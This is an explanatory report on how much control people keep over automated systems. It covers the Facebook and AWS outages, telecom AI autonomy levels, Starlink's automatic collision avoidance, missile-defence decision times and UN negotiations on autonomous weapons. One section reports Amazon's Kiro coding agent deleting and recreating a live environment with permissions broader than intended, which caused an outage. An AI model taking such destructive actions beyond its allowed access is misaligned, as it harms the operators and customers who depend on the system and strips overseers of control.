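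## Communications networks: the Facebook outage of 2021 and the Amazon outage of 2025

A ship's officer can take over from an autopilot in seconds, but engineers usually have to reach the software that runs a large data network through that same network. A failure can therefore lock them out of the controls they need to repair it, as happened to Facebook in 2021 and, to a lesser degree, to Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), in 2025.

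Both outages involved two basic parts of the internet. Routing directs traffic between networks, whose routers use the border gateway protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can deliver to. The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as facebook.com into the numerical addresses of servers.

### Facebook: one command and a faulty safeguard

A private backbone of fibre-optic cable, tens of thousands of miles long, connects Facebook's data centres to each other and to smaller sites that face the public internet. Engineers often take part of it offline for repairs or upgrades. During routine maintenance on 4 October 2021, a command meant to check the backbone's capacity instead took down every connection in it, according to the account Facebook (2021) published the next day.

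Facebook had software to audit such commands and stop dangerous ones, but a bug in the audit tool kept it from stopping this one. The company never published the command or the bug, and it declined to add anything when asked by Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether an engineer reading the command would have spotted the danger.

Facebook's DNS servers, at the smaller sites, were still working. Engineers had programmed them to withdraw their BGP announcements whenever they could not reach the data centres, because lost contact usually indicates a bad connection at that site. This rule is sensible when one site fails and the others can take over, but every site lost contact at once. All the DNS servers therefore withdrew their routes, and nobody outside could look up Facebook's addresses. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared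 from the Internet* says that to outsiders it looked as if someone had unplugged all the data centres together.

Facebook's engineers could not log in remotely. The separate network they kept for emergencies was also down, and many of their diagnostic tools relied on DNS. The company had to send people to the data centres, where defences against intruders slowed them down by making the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to modify, even in person. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a talk by an engineer at Facebook's parent company, Meta.

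Even after staff restored the backbone, switching everything back on at once could have overloaded equipment and caused new crashes, because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts. Staff had practised restoring services in "storm" drills, in which they deliberately take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. They had never rehearsed losing the entire backbone, but the drills helped them bring services back without another major failure. Bainbridge had recommended this kind of practice in 1983.

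Facebook considers better everyday security worth slower repairs. That is a reasonable defence of the locked doors, but it does not explain why the emergency network failed along with the main one.

### Amazon: two programs and an empty record

The AWS outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 in DynamoDB, a database service in Northern Virginia that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces it to the software that maintains DynamoDB's DNS records.

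DynamoDB uses a large and changing fleet of load balancers, which spread requests across servers. A program called the DNS Planner regularly plans which load balancers should receive traffic and how much. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply these plans. They run independently in separate groups of data centres so that updates can continue if one fails.

That night, one Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it, but ran unusually slowly. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied one of them. The fast Enactor then started a routine clean-up to delete plans much older than its own. At the same time, the slow Enactor, relying on its now outdated check, wrote its old plan over the new one for DynamoDB's main address in the region. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and left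 the address with an empty DNS record.

Engineers call this a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order. The software could not repair the damage, because deleting the active plan left every Enactor unable to apply another. The three copies of the Enactor could cover for one another if a machine failed, but they all had the same flaw.

Requiring a person to approve each plan might not have helped. An engineer who approved the old plan when the slow Enactor started would have been right to do so, but the approval would then have gone out of date, as the software's check did.

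AWS engineers identified the DNS problem in 50 minutes. By 1:15 a.m. they had repaired key internal tools with temporary fixes, and by 2:25 a.m. they had restored all the DNS information by hand. But other systems had failed in the meantime, and repairing those took much longer.

| Start of the problem, 20 October | What went wrong | What engineers did |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | The system that manages physical servers tried to re-establish contact with a huge number of them and could not keep up | Tried several fixes, then limited new work and restarted parts of the system from 4:14 a.m. |
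| 5:30 a.m. | Health checks failed on working load balancers, and software removed them from service | Switched off automatic failover at 9:36 a.m. and restored it at 2:09 p.m. |
| 6:21 a.m. | A backlog delayed the network settings that new virtual machines needed | Reduced the load until delays returned to normal at 10:36 a.m. |
| 7:04 a.m. | Lambda, a service that runs customers' code, lost part of its capacity | Held back less urgent work to protect requests that needed an immediate answer |

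Customers could not open a support case for the first three hours. AWS had designed its support centre to bypass the account system if that system did not respond, but it returned wrong responses, which blocked legitimate users. The outage also disrupted companies that rent AWS's computers, and heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that it disabled the messaging service Signal for hours.

### Access and understanding

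Throughout both outages, the companies' engineers had the formal authority to change anything. Facebook's main difficulty was access, since its engineers could confirm the problem only once they were inside the data centres. AWS's engineers could reach their systems fairly quickly, but they had no established procedure for recovering the one that manages physical servers. After repairing the DNS, they spent almost two hours finding an approach that worked, partly because they were careful not to make things worse.

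Automatic safeguards made both outages worse. Facebook's DNS servers withdrew their routes even though the servers still worked, and AWS's health checks took working load balancers out of service. A similar process spread a Microsoft outage on 12 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings* (2026). As some gateway servers stopped responding, traffic moved to the rest, until more than 80 per cent of them were unresponsive. Full recovery took over 24 hours.

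Such safeguards work well against isolated faults, but when many machines fail for the same reason, someone has to be able to turn the safeguards off. AWS's engineers turned off automatic failover about two hours and 45 minutes after their monitoring detected the problem. AWS also disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It could evidently operate without them for a while, although it did not explain how it kept the DNS records up to date.

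### How much of the network AI now runs

The software in these outages followed rules that engineers had written. Telephone and internet operators are now giving more of the work to AI. They measure their progress on a scale created by the industry association TM Forum, which runs from 0 (manual) to 5 (fully autonomous). The scale covers awareness, analysis, decision, execution and "intent", which means setting the goal, according to Telecoms Tech News (2026). The first four closely match the four functions in the 2000 model by Parasuraman and colleagues.

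At Level 3, machines help people decide but still rely on human oversight, according to a TM Forum text hosted by Nokia. At Level 4, software handles everything except setting the goal, which people and machines do together. The system sets its own goals only at Level 5. RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026) describes a similar path at the French operator Orange. Its software is to assist staff first, then recommend actions, then act within set limits, and eventually coordinate work across the whole network. Orange's Philippe Ensarguet wants operators to earn trust at each step.

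A Level 4 certificate applies to one task in one part of a network. In June 2026, Australia's NBN Co and its supplier Ericsson earned one for managing atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals. Their AI agent predicts the loss of quality, finds the cause and applies a fix, which it can reverse. It does this without human intervention in the "standard operational flow", so people's remaining role depends on how often something non-standard happens.

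In Malaysia, Digital Nasional Berhad (DNB) gained Level 4 certification for three categories of radio network fault that make up 98 per cent of its daily incidents, according to Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* (2026). DNB retains human supervision. If the software eventually resolved all those faults by itself, staff would handle only 2 per cent of incidents, probably the unusual ones, and would lack practice, as Bainbridge warned.

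TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026) reports that the number of Level 4 certificates rose within a year from 15 at six operators to 53 at 20, still fewer than three per operator. In a TM Forum survey, only 21 per cent of respondents put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19 per cent a year earlier. The research firm TeckNexus found that none of the 50 operators it tracks had removed human reviewers from exception handling. Some in the industry think the certificates are too generous. Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* quotes one view that automating a single function is not Level 4.

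Operators are nevertheless handing more network control to AI. Verizon is extending Ericsson's AI-based control software to its radio network across the United States, according to TelecomTV's *The week in AI-native telco (31 Oct-6 Nov 2026)* (2026), and has already eliminated manual intervention from one process for handing over connections. TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN* found that almost a third of the 80 companies surveyed had introduced generative AI into network operations. It also reports China Mobile's claim that Level 4 operations centres cut the staff needed for behind-the-scenes maintenance by more than 30 per cent and average repair times by 30 per cent. These figures do not show how repair times changed for the rarest and most serious faults.

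### Outages involving AI agents

No company appears to have publicly attributed an outage to a change that an AI agent made by itself. Amazon has come closest, in two incidents whose causes it disputes with the Financial Times.

In December 2025, a tool that shows AWS customers their spending failed for 13 hours in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. According to a newspaper report relayed by The Decoder, a technology news site, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee told the newspaper that agents had been involved in at least two outages, which were "small but entirely foreseeable".

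Amazon blamed user error in configuring access controls and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. According to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a news summary, Kiro normally needed two people to approve a change but had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. A person may therefore have given the agent too much access, which it then used badly. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the human mistake. But it also told the trade publication Capacity that it had since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests it considered the earlier checks too weak.

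The other incident affected Amazon's retail site. In March, Fortune (2026) quoted the company's explanation that an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon said its systems had let a user error spread too widely, and still described the cause as unrelated to AI, which is hard to accept because the bad advice came from an agent. The engineer may have shown automation bias, but Amazon did not say whether the engineer had reason to doubt the advice or time to check it.

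People can also blame AI before there is evidence that it was responsible. The day after Microsoft's outage in November 2026, a communications failure led the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to halt departures nationwide. Social media users blamed rogue AI for the disruptions that week. Microsoft ruled out AI agents as the cause in its preliminary report, and the head of the FAA said investigators had "zero evidence" of an AI-related cause.

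A less direct link to AI is more plausible. According to Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*, AI tools now find security flaws so quickly that Microsoft fixed about 1,400 in one monthly update, up from about 170 a year earlier. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some of the resulting patches caused system failures. With eight times as many fixes, the same number of testers have an eighth of the time for each. However, Microsoft traced its outage to a defect introduced in July, and the FAA was examining network equipment, so neither failure clearly fits this explanation.

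### The operators' case

Operators argue that no human team could run these networks by hand. A large operator manages equipment from several suppliers across millions of radio cells and service settings, and receives more alarms in a day than its control room staff can read. AWS makes a similar point about DynamoDB, which uses hundreds of thousands of DNS records. Checking 200,000 records for one minute each would take about 3,300 hours, so a daily check would require more than 400 people working eight-hour shifts. A daily check would also be too slow, because software has to redirect traffic within moments of a hardware failure.

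Manual changes also cause outages. TM Forum attributes the overwhelming majority of network outages to human error during changes, though it gives no figure and exists partly to promote automation. In February 2024, an AT&T employee's misconfiguration caused a 12-hour outage that blocked more than 92 million calls, including over 25,000 to emergency services, according to SC Media's *AT&T outage blocked more than 25,000 emergency calls, says FCC*. The US communications regulator also found that AT&T had skipped peer review and had not tested adequately. Either better automation or a check by a colleague could have prevented the error.

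The argument from scale is convincing for routine work, but it does not show that software should be able to delete a plan in use or take unlimited equipment out of service. After its outage, AWS decided to add protections against incorrect DNS plans and to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Software can enforce such limits without slowing down. But Facebook's audit tool was also such a limit, and it failed, so engineers need to test these limits and have a way into the system that still works if the limits fail.

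AI agents complicate this because their actions are harder to predict than those of a program with fixed rules. TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* describes operators' concern that they may be unable to prove what an agent did, why it did it, or whether it stayed within its limits. The Norwegian operator Telenor is reviewing its recovery plans in case advanced AI creates new kinds of crisis. Carrying out those plans will require people who know the network well, so operators should be cautious about cutting these people's jobs when automation reduces the daily workload.

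## Satellites: collision avoidance and missile defence at machine speed

Satellite operators can reach their satellites only by radio, whereas Facebook's engineers could drive to the data centres when they were locked out of their network. A satellite in low orbit also travels more than seven kilometres every second. SpaceX lets its Starlink internet satellites avoid collisions by themselves. The US government also plans to put missile interceptors in orbit, which would give people seconds instead of hours to make a decision.

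### From tracking data to a probability

The US military tracks objects in orbit and warns satellite operators when two may pass close to each other. Software predicts both paths, finds the moment of closest approach and calculates how far apart the objects will be. The prediction is uncertain because tracking is imperfect and the slight air resistance in orbit varies with solar activity, so the software also calculates the probability of a collision.

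A simplified formula, which assumes that the uncertainty is the same in every direction across the encounter, shows how the parts combine:

P ≈ (R² / 2σ²) × e^(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the predicted miss distance, σ is the uncertainty in that prediction and R is the combined radius of the two objects. Suppose R is 10 metres and d is 500 metres. If σ is 200 metres, the probability is about 1 in 18,000. If better tracking halves σ to 100 metres without changing d, the probability falls to about 1 in 54 million.

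Operators move a satellite when the estimated probability of collision reaches a threshold, usually 1 in 10,000 but 3 in 10 million for Starlink. In the first example, a Starlink satellite would move and most others would not, while in the second none would.

At most organisations, crossing the threshold only starts a discussion. Mediasat's *Starlink satellites dodged collisions over 207,000 times in six months* (2026), which summarises an essay in The Space Review, describes how NASA flags a dangerous approach, assesses the risk and only then decides whether to move. At the European Space Agency (ESA), several teams typically start work on a plan. They can consider how old the data are, whether the other satellite can move, and how much fuel is left. Many organisations keep analysts on call around the clock for such decisions, according to *Collision avoidance*, published by the German Aerospace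 Center.

A Starlink satellite plans its own manoeuvre and fires its thrusters without waiting for approval. SpaceX's staff are on the loop, on call at all hours and able to order a satellite to stay on its path if the other operator prefers to move, according to Wccftech's *Starlink Responds To NASA Concerns & Shares Key Safety Features*. SpaceX is more cautious near crewed space stations. Its planners design paths weeks ahead to keep satellites well away, and its operations team monitors possible close approaches, according to SpaceX's *Starlink Conjunction Avoidance with Crewed Space Stations*.

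### More than a thousand manoeuvres a day

SpaceX (2026) told the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses its satellites, that the satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between 1 December 2025 and 31 May 2026. That is about 1,138 a day, or one every 76 seconds. If an analyst spent an hour on each, SpaceX would need 142 analysts working eight-hour shifts every day.

A large company could afford that, so approving each manoeuvre would be impractical but not impossible. The bigger problem is that, at a probability of 3 in 10 million, only one warning in about 3.3 million would be of a real collision. It is hard to see how an analyst could stay attentive to such a job, or what she could add to the calculation.

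SpaceX can set a low threshold and react to tiny risks because the process is automated and nobody has to discuss them. Without the automation, it would have to raise the threshold or hire many more people. Its managers probably have more control over outcomes than they would if they approved each manoeuvre. But the manoeuvres use fuel and sometimes interrupt service, and each one also changes the predictions for other satellites nearby.

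The filing lists 22 cases in which a satellite did not reduce the risk as intended, about one for every 9,400 manoeuvres. Predictions for the other object were too poor or arrived too late in 19 of them, and the website that distributes the warnings was down in the other three. SpaceX attributes none of the failures to a bad decision by the satellite, but this is the company's own account. Few other operators have to publish comparable figures.

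Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, thinks SpaceX does "excellent" work but expects a collision anyway. In Infobae's *Así esquiva Starlink la basura espacial* (2026), he reasons that if each manoeuvre leaves a risk of one in a million and a company makes a million manoeuvres, the leftover risks add up to a risk the company cannot remove. His figure is probably only an illustration, since Starlink satellites already manoeuvre at risks below one in a million. If each manoeuvre left a risk of 3 in 100 million, a million manoeuvres would produce an average of 0.03 collisions, rather than the one implied by Lewis's figure. The risk would still accumulate, and SpaceX expects to make more than a million manoeuvres a year from 2030.

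### Aeolus and Starlink 44

In 2019, ESA moved a satellite out of the way of a large constellation for the first time. Its wind-measuring satellite Aeolus was due to pass close to Starlink 44 on Monday 2 September. SpaceX had been lowering Starlink 44's orbit to test its thrusters. The table combines ESA's (2019) account with SpaceX's version, as reported in The Space Review's *Keeping satellites from going bump in the night*.

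| Time | Risk of collision | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 28 August | About 1 in 50,000, according to SpaceX | ESA contacted SpaceX, which replied within a day that it did not plan to move |
| Thursday evening | Above 1 in 10,000 for the first time | ESA prepared to raise Aeolus by 350 metres |
| Sunday | About 1 in 1,000 | ESA made the final decision and sent the commands |
| Monday, 10:14 to 10:18 UTC | | Aeolus fired its thrusters three times |
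| Monday, 11:02 UTC | | Predicted time of the encounter |

One news report claimed that SpaceX had "refused" to move Starlink 44. SpaceX said it initially decided not to move the satellite because the risk was low at the time, and that a bug in its paging system then prevented the operator on duty from seeing ESA's later messages. SpaceX had also switched off automatic avoidance on Starlink 44 because it used the system only on satellites in their working orbits.

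Both teams had days to act, and ESA had good enough information to avoid the collision. SpaceX's operator had the authority to move Starlink 44 but did not know that the risk had grown, so by the weekend she had control in name only. ESA blamed nobody. Holger Krag, its head of space safety, pointed to the lack of traffic rules and to a process that relied on emails, which he called "archaic".

ESA's remedy was more automation, but a lower threshold for moving would also have helped. A risk of 1 in 50,000 is about 67 times the level at which Starlink satellites now move, so under today's rule, with automatic avoidance switched on, Starlink 44 would have moved after the first warning. ESA would still have needed to know about that move, because two satellites that avoid each other without coordinating can both move into the same space. ESA could safely move Aeolus late because SpaceX had told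 it that Starlink 44 would stay where it was.

### When the other satellite moves without warning

On 1 October 2025, a Starlink satellite was due to pass about nine kilometres from another company's satellite. Four and a half hours before the pass, the other satellite manoeuvred, which cut the predicted distance to 57 metres. SpaceX's Stargaze system, which tracks objects using the navigation cameras on Starlink satellites, detected the change within an hour. The Starlink satellite then moved, increasing the distance to about a kilometre, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX : deux satellites à 134 mètres, les opérateurs mis en cause*.

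SpaceX's *Stargaze*, which evidently describes the same encounter, argues that the company might not have avoided the danger if its response had required human approval. That is possible, but the argument is weak in this case because more than three hours remained after the detection, and an engineer on call could have approved one urgent manoeuvre in minutes. The faster tracking probably mattered more than the lack of human approval. The number of manoeuvres is a better argument for automatic avoidance than the speed of this one.

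In August 2026, an updated warning reached another Starlink satellite only 30 minutes before the closest approach, too late for it to fire its thrusters. It turned its body and solar panels edge-on to present the smallest possible target, and the two satellites passed 134 metres apart. SpaceX says the other satellite's operator could have prevented the close approach by announcing its manoeuvre.

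Sometimes it is unclear who should have given the warning. In December 2025, a satellite launched by the Chinese company CAS Space passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite, and a SpaceX vice president complained that nobody had coordinated with existing operators. CAS Space replied that it had checked its launch time against known objects and that the encounter, if confirmed, came almost 48 hours after it had released its payloads (Thubron, *SpaceX says a near-collision with Chinese satellite shows how crowded orbit has become*). According to SpaceX's filing, checks on a launch end before the US military has catalogued the new satellites, which can take from a day to several weeks. The filing attributes five of its 22 failures to this gap, three of them involving satellites from the CAS Space launch.

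### The rules people kept for themselves

When satellites avoid collisions automatically, people still set the rules, including when a satellite should move, which of two satellites should give way, and what operators tell each other. Most of the trouble since 2019 has come from deciding which satellite gives way and from communication between operators.

No treaty sets a right of way in orbit, but in practice Starlink usually yields. Outside special agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the six months covered by the filing. When another operator's satellite passes through Starlink's orbits, SpaceX often agrees to divide responsibility by time. The visiting satellite moves if the danger appears early, and the Starlink satellite takes over as the encounter gets closer. This leaves the Starlink satellite time to move if the visitor fails to act.

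NASA has shown that software can also determine which satellite moves. In an experiment called Starling 1.5, one of its satellites used a screening service built by SpaceX to accept responsibility for avoiding a Starlink satellite, then planned and carried out the manoeuvre. But yielding by default works less well when several constellations do it, because two automated satellites that both default to moving need a rule for which one does.

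The weakest point in collision avoidance is information about where other satellites will go. SpaceX publishes its satellites' predicted paths every hour. In 2026 Starlink satellites encountered about 650 other satellites that could manoeuvre, and only about half of their operators shared such data. Over six months, SpaceX counted about 164,000 close approaches within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre, or about 900 a day, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026). Not all of them were dangerous, but Starlink might have learned too late of any that were.

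UA.News' *SpaceX calls for data sharing after Starlink close approaches* reports that no global treaty or standard requires operators to share positions and planned manoeuvres. SpaceX mainly blames Chinese and Russian operators, though some in the United States, Europe and Japan also withhold data. Some want to protect commercial information, and others cannot get their government's permission.

SpaceX is not neutral, since it owns about two-thirds of the active satellites in low orbit and a sharing rule would make its business easier. TechRider's *Starlink a evitat peste 300.000 de coliziuni ale sateliților în 2025* reports that SpaceX has also accused the Japanese company Astroscale of an unannounced manoeuvre, and that Astroscale denies this, saying it gave notice and followed Japanese guidelines. Samantha Lawler of the University of Regina objects that SpaceX effectively controls the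 orbit it shares with one Chinese satellite, Honghu-2, although international law gives everyone access to space. Her objection has some force, but it does not weaken the case for sharing flight paths, which would also protect small operators.

ESA has proposed separating the assessment of a situation, the decision about what to do, and the authority to carry it out. Operators could approve small, reversible corrections in advance, while large orbit changes would face stricter conditions. Mediasat reports the underlying worry that, once software handles the whole chain, a probability estimate is in effect enough to authorise a manoeuvre. Starlink's system already works much like that for routine manoeuvres. ESA's proposal would add most where a manoeuvre affects others in ways the probability does not reflect.

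### How much autonomy, and how much trust

Engineers have begun to describe these arrangements with scales like those for cars and aircraft. *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) proposes six levels.

| Level | What the spacecraft does | What people on the ground do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Switches to a safe mode when something goes wrong | Analyse everything and command every other action |
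| 1 | Reports on its own condition and surroundings | Command every action |
| 2 | Forecasts risks and proposes remedies | Evaluate the proposals and start any action |
| 3 | Acts on faults and risks without approval | Approve plans for the mission |
| 4 | Makes and carries out mission plans | Monitor its decisions regularly |
| 5 | Sets the mission's parameters as well | Check occasionally |

Starlink's collision avoidance fits level 3, the lowest level at which a spacecraft acts on a risk without approval. The scale does not measure how well the spacecraft acts. Baker and Phillips acknowledge that their definitions are loose and offer little help to designers. They intended the levels mainly for explaining satellites to lawmakers and the public.

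*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) rates autonomous space systems on two separate nine-step scales. The first measures technical readiness, from an idea with no code to a system proven on several missions. The second measures trust. At its first step, the designer finds the system's expected performance acceptable. By the fifth, an operator understands and accepts its performance in a simulation. The ninth requires acceptance by the whole community of operators, including in conditions known to cause errors. Operators can be overconfident in a system that isn't ready, or waste a ready one by trusting it too little.

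The paper also describes ways to build trust in the software gradually. The software can choose an action without carrying it out, so that operators can compare its choice with their own. Two satellites can practise a close approach while 50 kilometres apart, using false data that puts them one kilometre apart. SpaceX did something similar in 2019, when ground controllers double-checked its satellites' decisions. Starlink's system has since had hundreds of thousands of real encounters to learn from, but a weapon meant to defend against a nuclear attack would have none before it was needed.

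### The boost-phase time budget

Golden Dome is a planned US missile defence system that President Trump ordered in January 2025. The order called for interceptors in orbit that could hit missiles in their boost phase, while their engines are still burning. A missile is easiest to see then and has not yet released its warheads or decoys. The boost phase of an intercontinental missile lasts roughly four minutes with liquid fuel and three with solid fuel.

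Much of that time cannot be used to make a decision. Suppose satellites need 45 seconds to detect the missile and work out its path, and the nearest interceptor is 400 kilometres away and averages four kilometres a second.

| Seconds | Solid fuel | Liquid fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Boost phase | 180 | 240 |
| Detection and tracking | −45 | −45 |
| Interceptor's flight | −100 | −100 |
| Left for a decision | 35 | 95 |

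An officer would have 35 seconds to notice the alert, rule out a space launch or a test, and give the order, with little chance of consulting anyone. If the missile burned for only two minutes, the interceptor would have to launch 25 seconds before tracking was complete, so even an instant automated decision would come too late.

The Pentagon could give people more time to decide whether to fire, but it would need more interceptors. With no pause for a decision, an interceptor in this example could reach a solid-fuel missile 540 kilometres away. A 30-second pause would shorten its reach to 420 kilometres and reduce the area it covers by about 40 per cent. Covering the same territory would then require about 65 per cent more interceptors. Budget pressure would therefore push officials towards automatic fire even if they preferred human approval.

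More interceptors would also mean more traffic. The Pentagon would have good military reasons not to publish the interceptors' paths, and SpaceX complains when other operators withhold theirs.

### Authorising fire in advance

The Pentagon says a person is always in the loop for critical decisions, without saying who would authorise an interceptor to fire, or when. An officer might approve each shot, or a commander might switch the system to automatic hours earlier. Under the Pentagon's rules, switching it to automatic could also count as human judgement.

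Directive 3000.09 exempts some supervised weapons from its special review, such as those that defend crewed bases or ships against attacks that leave little time to respond. Because the exemption is for local defence, interceptors that protect a whole country from orbit would probably need the review.

The case for authorising fire in advance is strong if the alternative is not firing at all. Nobody is aboard a nuclear missile, and one that gets through can destroy a city. Officials could decide calmly which launch areas, flight paths and numbers of missiles should trigger a response. Patriot's record against ballistic missiles in 2003 supports automatic fire when the target really is a missile.

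Identification is again the difficulty, because a rocket carrying a satellite or a crew can look much like a missile in its first minutes. There were more than 250 orbital launches in 2024. Shooting down such a rocket could kill astronauts or start the war that the system was meant to prevent. Software could exclude launches that other countries had announced, but they might not announce every launch, and the Pentagon might not believe them.

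A narrower authorisation would reduce the risk. Commanders could leave automatic fire off in peacetime and switch it on for a particular area and a limited number of hours when they had other evidence of an attack. This would weaken protection against a surprise launch. Switching the system on would also become the real decision to fire, so whoever gave that order would need the time and information that such a decision requires.

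## The United Nations text on autonomous weapons: what human control requires

If a weapon finds its target hours after a commander authorised it to fire, it is hard to say when a person controls the attack, or whether anyone does. Governments have argued about this in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. On 5 September 2026, the treaty's expert group agreed on a text about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The text is not binding. The treaty's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked it.

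### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision that requires states to review the legality of new weapons, put forward the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. The term shifted attention from how intelligent a machine is to what people must do in an attack. Article 36 (2016) later proposed four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human judgement, with the potential to intervene in time; and accountability. It also suggested defining lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) as weapons with some autonomy that lack the necessary human control. Every LAWS would then be unacceptable by definition, because a weapon under enough human control would not count as a LAWS.

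According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, diplomats agreed in 2013 to hold informal expert meetings, which a formal group of governmental experts later replaced. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, reprinted in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Under these principles, people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles refer to "human-machine interaction" but do not specify how much control humans must have.

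Two years later, most states at a review conference wanted to negotiate new law. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing those negotiations. The conference agreed only to ten more days of talks in 2022. In 2023, the member states gave the experts three years to write "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty or something weaker.

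The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a draft text, which by 2025 contained the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This joined the campaigners' word "control" to something close to the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It had a similar weakness, because delegates could disagree about what a given context required. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that delegates were asked whether people could satisfy the phrase by exercising judgement only before a system selects its target. The programme of the final session, published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), included a side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

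### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if an operator sets the target's parameters beforehand or uses it only to destroy objects.

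The agreed version kept the core of this definition. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία 128 χωρών για τον ορισμό των αυτόνομων οπλικών συστημάτων* (2026), a Greek news article, quotes it as one or more weapons that can work together to identify, select and engage a target with force, without human intervention. But delegates argued until the last evening over how much it should cover, and the chair read out his understanding of it before delegates adopted the definition. An automatic United Nations transcript records his statement, though its wording may not be exact.

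The chair reads the words "is capable of" as governing the whole definition, so the test is what a system can do, regardless of its designers' intent or its main function. A Patriot battery would therefore seem to count as a LAWS even in semi-automatic mode, because its crew can switch it to automatic. A government's promise to leave the automatic mode off would not take the weapon out of the definition.

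The other dispute was over the phrase "specific group of targets", which distinguishes attacks on targets that people have chosen. If an officer sends a weapon to destroy a column of six tanks he has identified, the column is a specific group. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다* (2026), an account by a Korean peace campaigner who attended, reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Pakistan, Brazil and others wanted "group of specific targets" instead. Pakistan feared that a profile, such as people in uniform carrying weapons, could pass for a specific group. Software that selected its own targets by that profile would then fall outside the definition. As an example of someone who could fit such a profile, the campaigner describes a farmer in a khaki shirt with a long tool over his shoulder.

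The original phrase stayed, but the chair largely answered Pakistan's objection by saying that the definition still covers a system that itself decides which members of a category to attack. But a spoken explanation is easier to dispute later than a sentence in the text would have been.

### "Control and human judgment"

The December draft called for "human judgement and control". In September the chair proposed reversing the order to "control and human judgment". The transcript of the debate, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026), shows why governments spent days on the wording.

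Israel argued that people could read the old phrase as requiring continuous human control of a weapon in operation. It wanted to count the judgement people exercise earlier, when they design a system, plan a mission or switch the weapon on. The United Kingdom said that armed forces use many kinds of control, of which human mechanisms are only one. Pakistan replied that if the text applied "human" only to "judgment", a reader might conclude that a machine can control itself. According to OhmyNews, Egypt similarly worried that a state could fit a safety device to a machine and claim to have complied.

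The United States, Japan and South Korea also favoured the reversal, while Ireland, Norway, Brazil and China preferred the original order. The order was reversed, but OhmyNews reports that Ireland and Norway secured an extra sentence. It says that however control is exercised, people need to judge which measures are necessary to comply with international humanitarian law (IHL) and "to implement such measures in practice".

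Norway had proposed a stricter rule, under which people would have to remain able to act on their judgements while the weapon was operating, including when circumstances changed. Singapore objected to a similar proposal from Ireland because air defences have only seconds to respond, too little time for a person to intervene usefully. Norway answered that it was not asking for constant control, but that if the law requires a judgement at a particular moment, people must be able to apply it to the weapon at that moment.

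Suppose an officer sends an armed drone to search a ten-kilometre square for tanks for one hour, and cannot recall it. She has judged what limits are necessary and applied them, so she appears to meet the added sentence. But if a convoy of refugees drives into the square after ten minutes, she can do nothing, because she had effective control only at launch. That may be acceptable over the open sea, but much less so near a town. Pakistan made the same point by distinguishing care from capacity, since a careful commander may still be unable to affect what a weapon does next.

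The ICRC, which campaigns for binding rules, told the group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack. It also does not insist on direct control of the weapon itself. On that view, a fast automatic defence can be lawful if its users can anticipate and limit what it will hit. The two camps are therefore closer than the dispute over word order suggests, and they disagree mainly about what must remain possible after launch.

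### Which measures survived

The December draft listed practical measures that states should take to ensure human judgement and control. The table shows what happened to the most important ones in the September session.

| Measure in the December draft | What happened to it in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Limits on types of target, duration and area | The chair's September proposal kept them |
| A limit on the number of engagements | The chair's proposal dropped it; Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked for it back |
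| No significant change of mission parameters by the system without human intervention | Missing from the final report, according to France |
| Timely deactivation, or a way for the weapon to disable itself | Pakistan still cited the ability to deactivate as a form of human control in September |
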